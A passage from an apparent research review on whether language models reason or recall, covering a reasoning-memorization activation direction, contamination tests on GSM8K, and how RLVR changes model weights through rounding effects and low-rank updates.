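Other researchers have looked for a general difference between reasoning and recall. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave models questions that mainly need reasoning, such as arithmetic problems, and questions that mainly need memory, such as asking for a capital city. At each layer, they averaged the activations at the last token of the question and took the difference:

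r = mean(h for reasoning questions) − mean(h for memory questions)

Here h is the list of activations, so r points from memory questions towards reasoning questions. Adding a multiple of r while Llama-3-8B answered raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 49.0% to 53.1%, and its accuracy on reasoning questions in a harder version of MMLU from 24.2% to 33.5%. For OLMo 2, the gain on GSM8K was only 0.8 points. In three of the four model families, the direction behaved much the same before and after instruction tuning, so it probably formed during pre-training.

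Hong and colleagues then used the direction to look for contamination. They compared GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic, which contains 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K questions, with different numbers and other details. Subtracting the direction lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, where a mild subtraction slightly raised it. They suggest that the models had seen GSM8K and answered partly from memory. That is plausible, though the new versions may also be harder. A stronger test would be to find the GSM8K questions for which OLMo 2's activations resemble those for memory questions, and check whether those questions appear in its public training data.

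The direction may mostly reflect what kind of question the model is reading. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested a small Qwen3 model on 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. One direction separated them with 99.75% accuracy, but a classifier that used only the words in each question reached 96%. Our remainder problem contains the words of a mathematics problem whether the model calculates 49 or remembers it. Direct comparisons of seen and unseen problems, like those Gwak and colleagues made with their detector, are closer to what we need.

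RLVR may also change the direction. Nabi compared the base model with a publicly released version trained with GRPO. The cosine similarity between the two models' directions averaged 0.45, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The GRPO model's direction also separated the questions almost perfectly. Nabi didn't train the GRPO model, so other differences in training may explain some of the change. Still, a recall detector built before RLVR would need retesting afterwards.

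### How much RLVR changes the weights

If RLVR only draws out what a model already knows, we might expect it to change the weights very little. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of the parameters in the ten models they studied. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that RLVR left 36% to 92% of stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning.

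Much of this apparent sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, its values are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of 0.000001 is rounded away. Training software often keeps a more precise 32-bit copy, in which about 60 such updates in the same direction can add up to enough to change the 16-bit value. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that under 1% of the 16-bit weights changed at each update, compared with more than 99.4% of the 32-bit ones. RLVR therefore seems to change nearly every weight, though most only very slightly.

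Tiny changes can still have a large effect if they all push in the same direction. Suppose a neuron multiplies each of 3,584 inputs, all either +1 or −1, by a weight and adds up the results. If training shifts every weight by 0.001 in the direction of its input's sign, the total rises by about 3.6. If that total sets the log-odds of looking for the repeating cycle in our remainder problem, the odds go up 36-fold, and a model that looked for it in 4% of attempts now does so in 60%. A shift this small could just as easily make the model more likely to recall "49".

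Morris and colleagues' 13 trained parameters work in a similar way. Each controls a fixed pattern of changes spread over many weights, so training them altered far more than 13 weights. The size of an update doesn't show whether training drew out a method or a set of answers.

The location of the changes doesn't show this either. Zhu and colleagues compared five RLVR versions of one model, each trained on different data, looking at the weights that form attention queries in one layer. Of the weights that changed in at least one of two versions, an average of 58% changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. So where RLVR changes a model depends partly on the starting model, whatever the training data. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that RLVR changes the middle layers most, so a large change there isn't in itself a sign of recall.

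The structure of the update may be more informative. Researchers can break the change in a weight matrix into a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part detects one pattern v in a layer's input and adds one pattern u to its output, with strength σ. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes most of the gain in reasoning to the strongest part alone. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained models on number puzzles and, every ten steps, kept only that part of the update, scaled up to the size of the full update. These models earned clearly lower rewards on the training problems than models trained with ordinary GRPO, but did almost as well on the test set.

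Ye and colleagues infer that the rest of the update mostly fits the model to its training problems. If so, comparing the parts could help separate a general skill from answers learned during RLVR. But the rewards might also be lower because repeatedly discarding parts of the update made the model's sampled attempts less consistent. When the researchers removed the discarded parts from finished models, most of the models got worse at following instructions and answering general-knowledge questions, so those parts held more than memorized answers.
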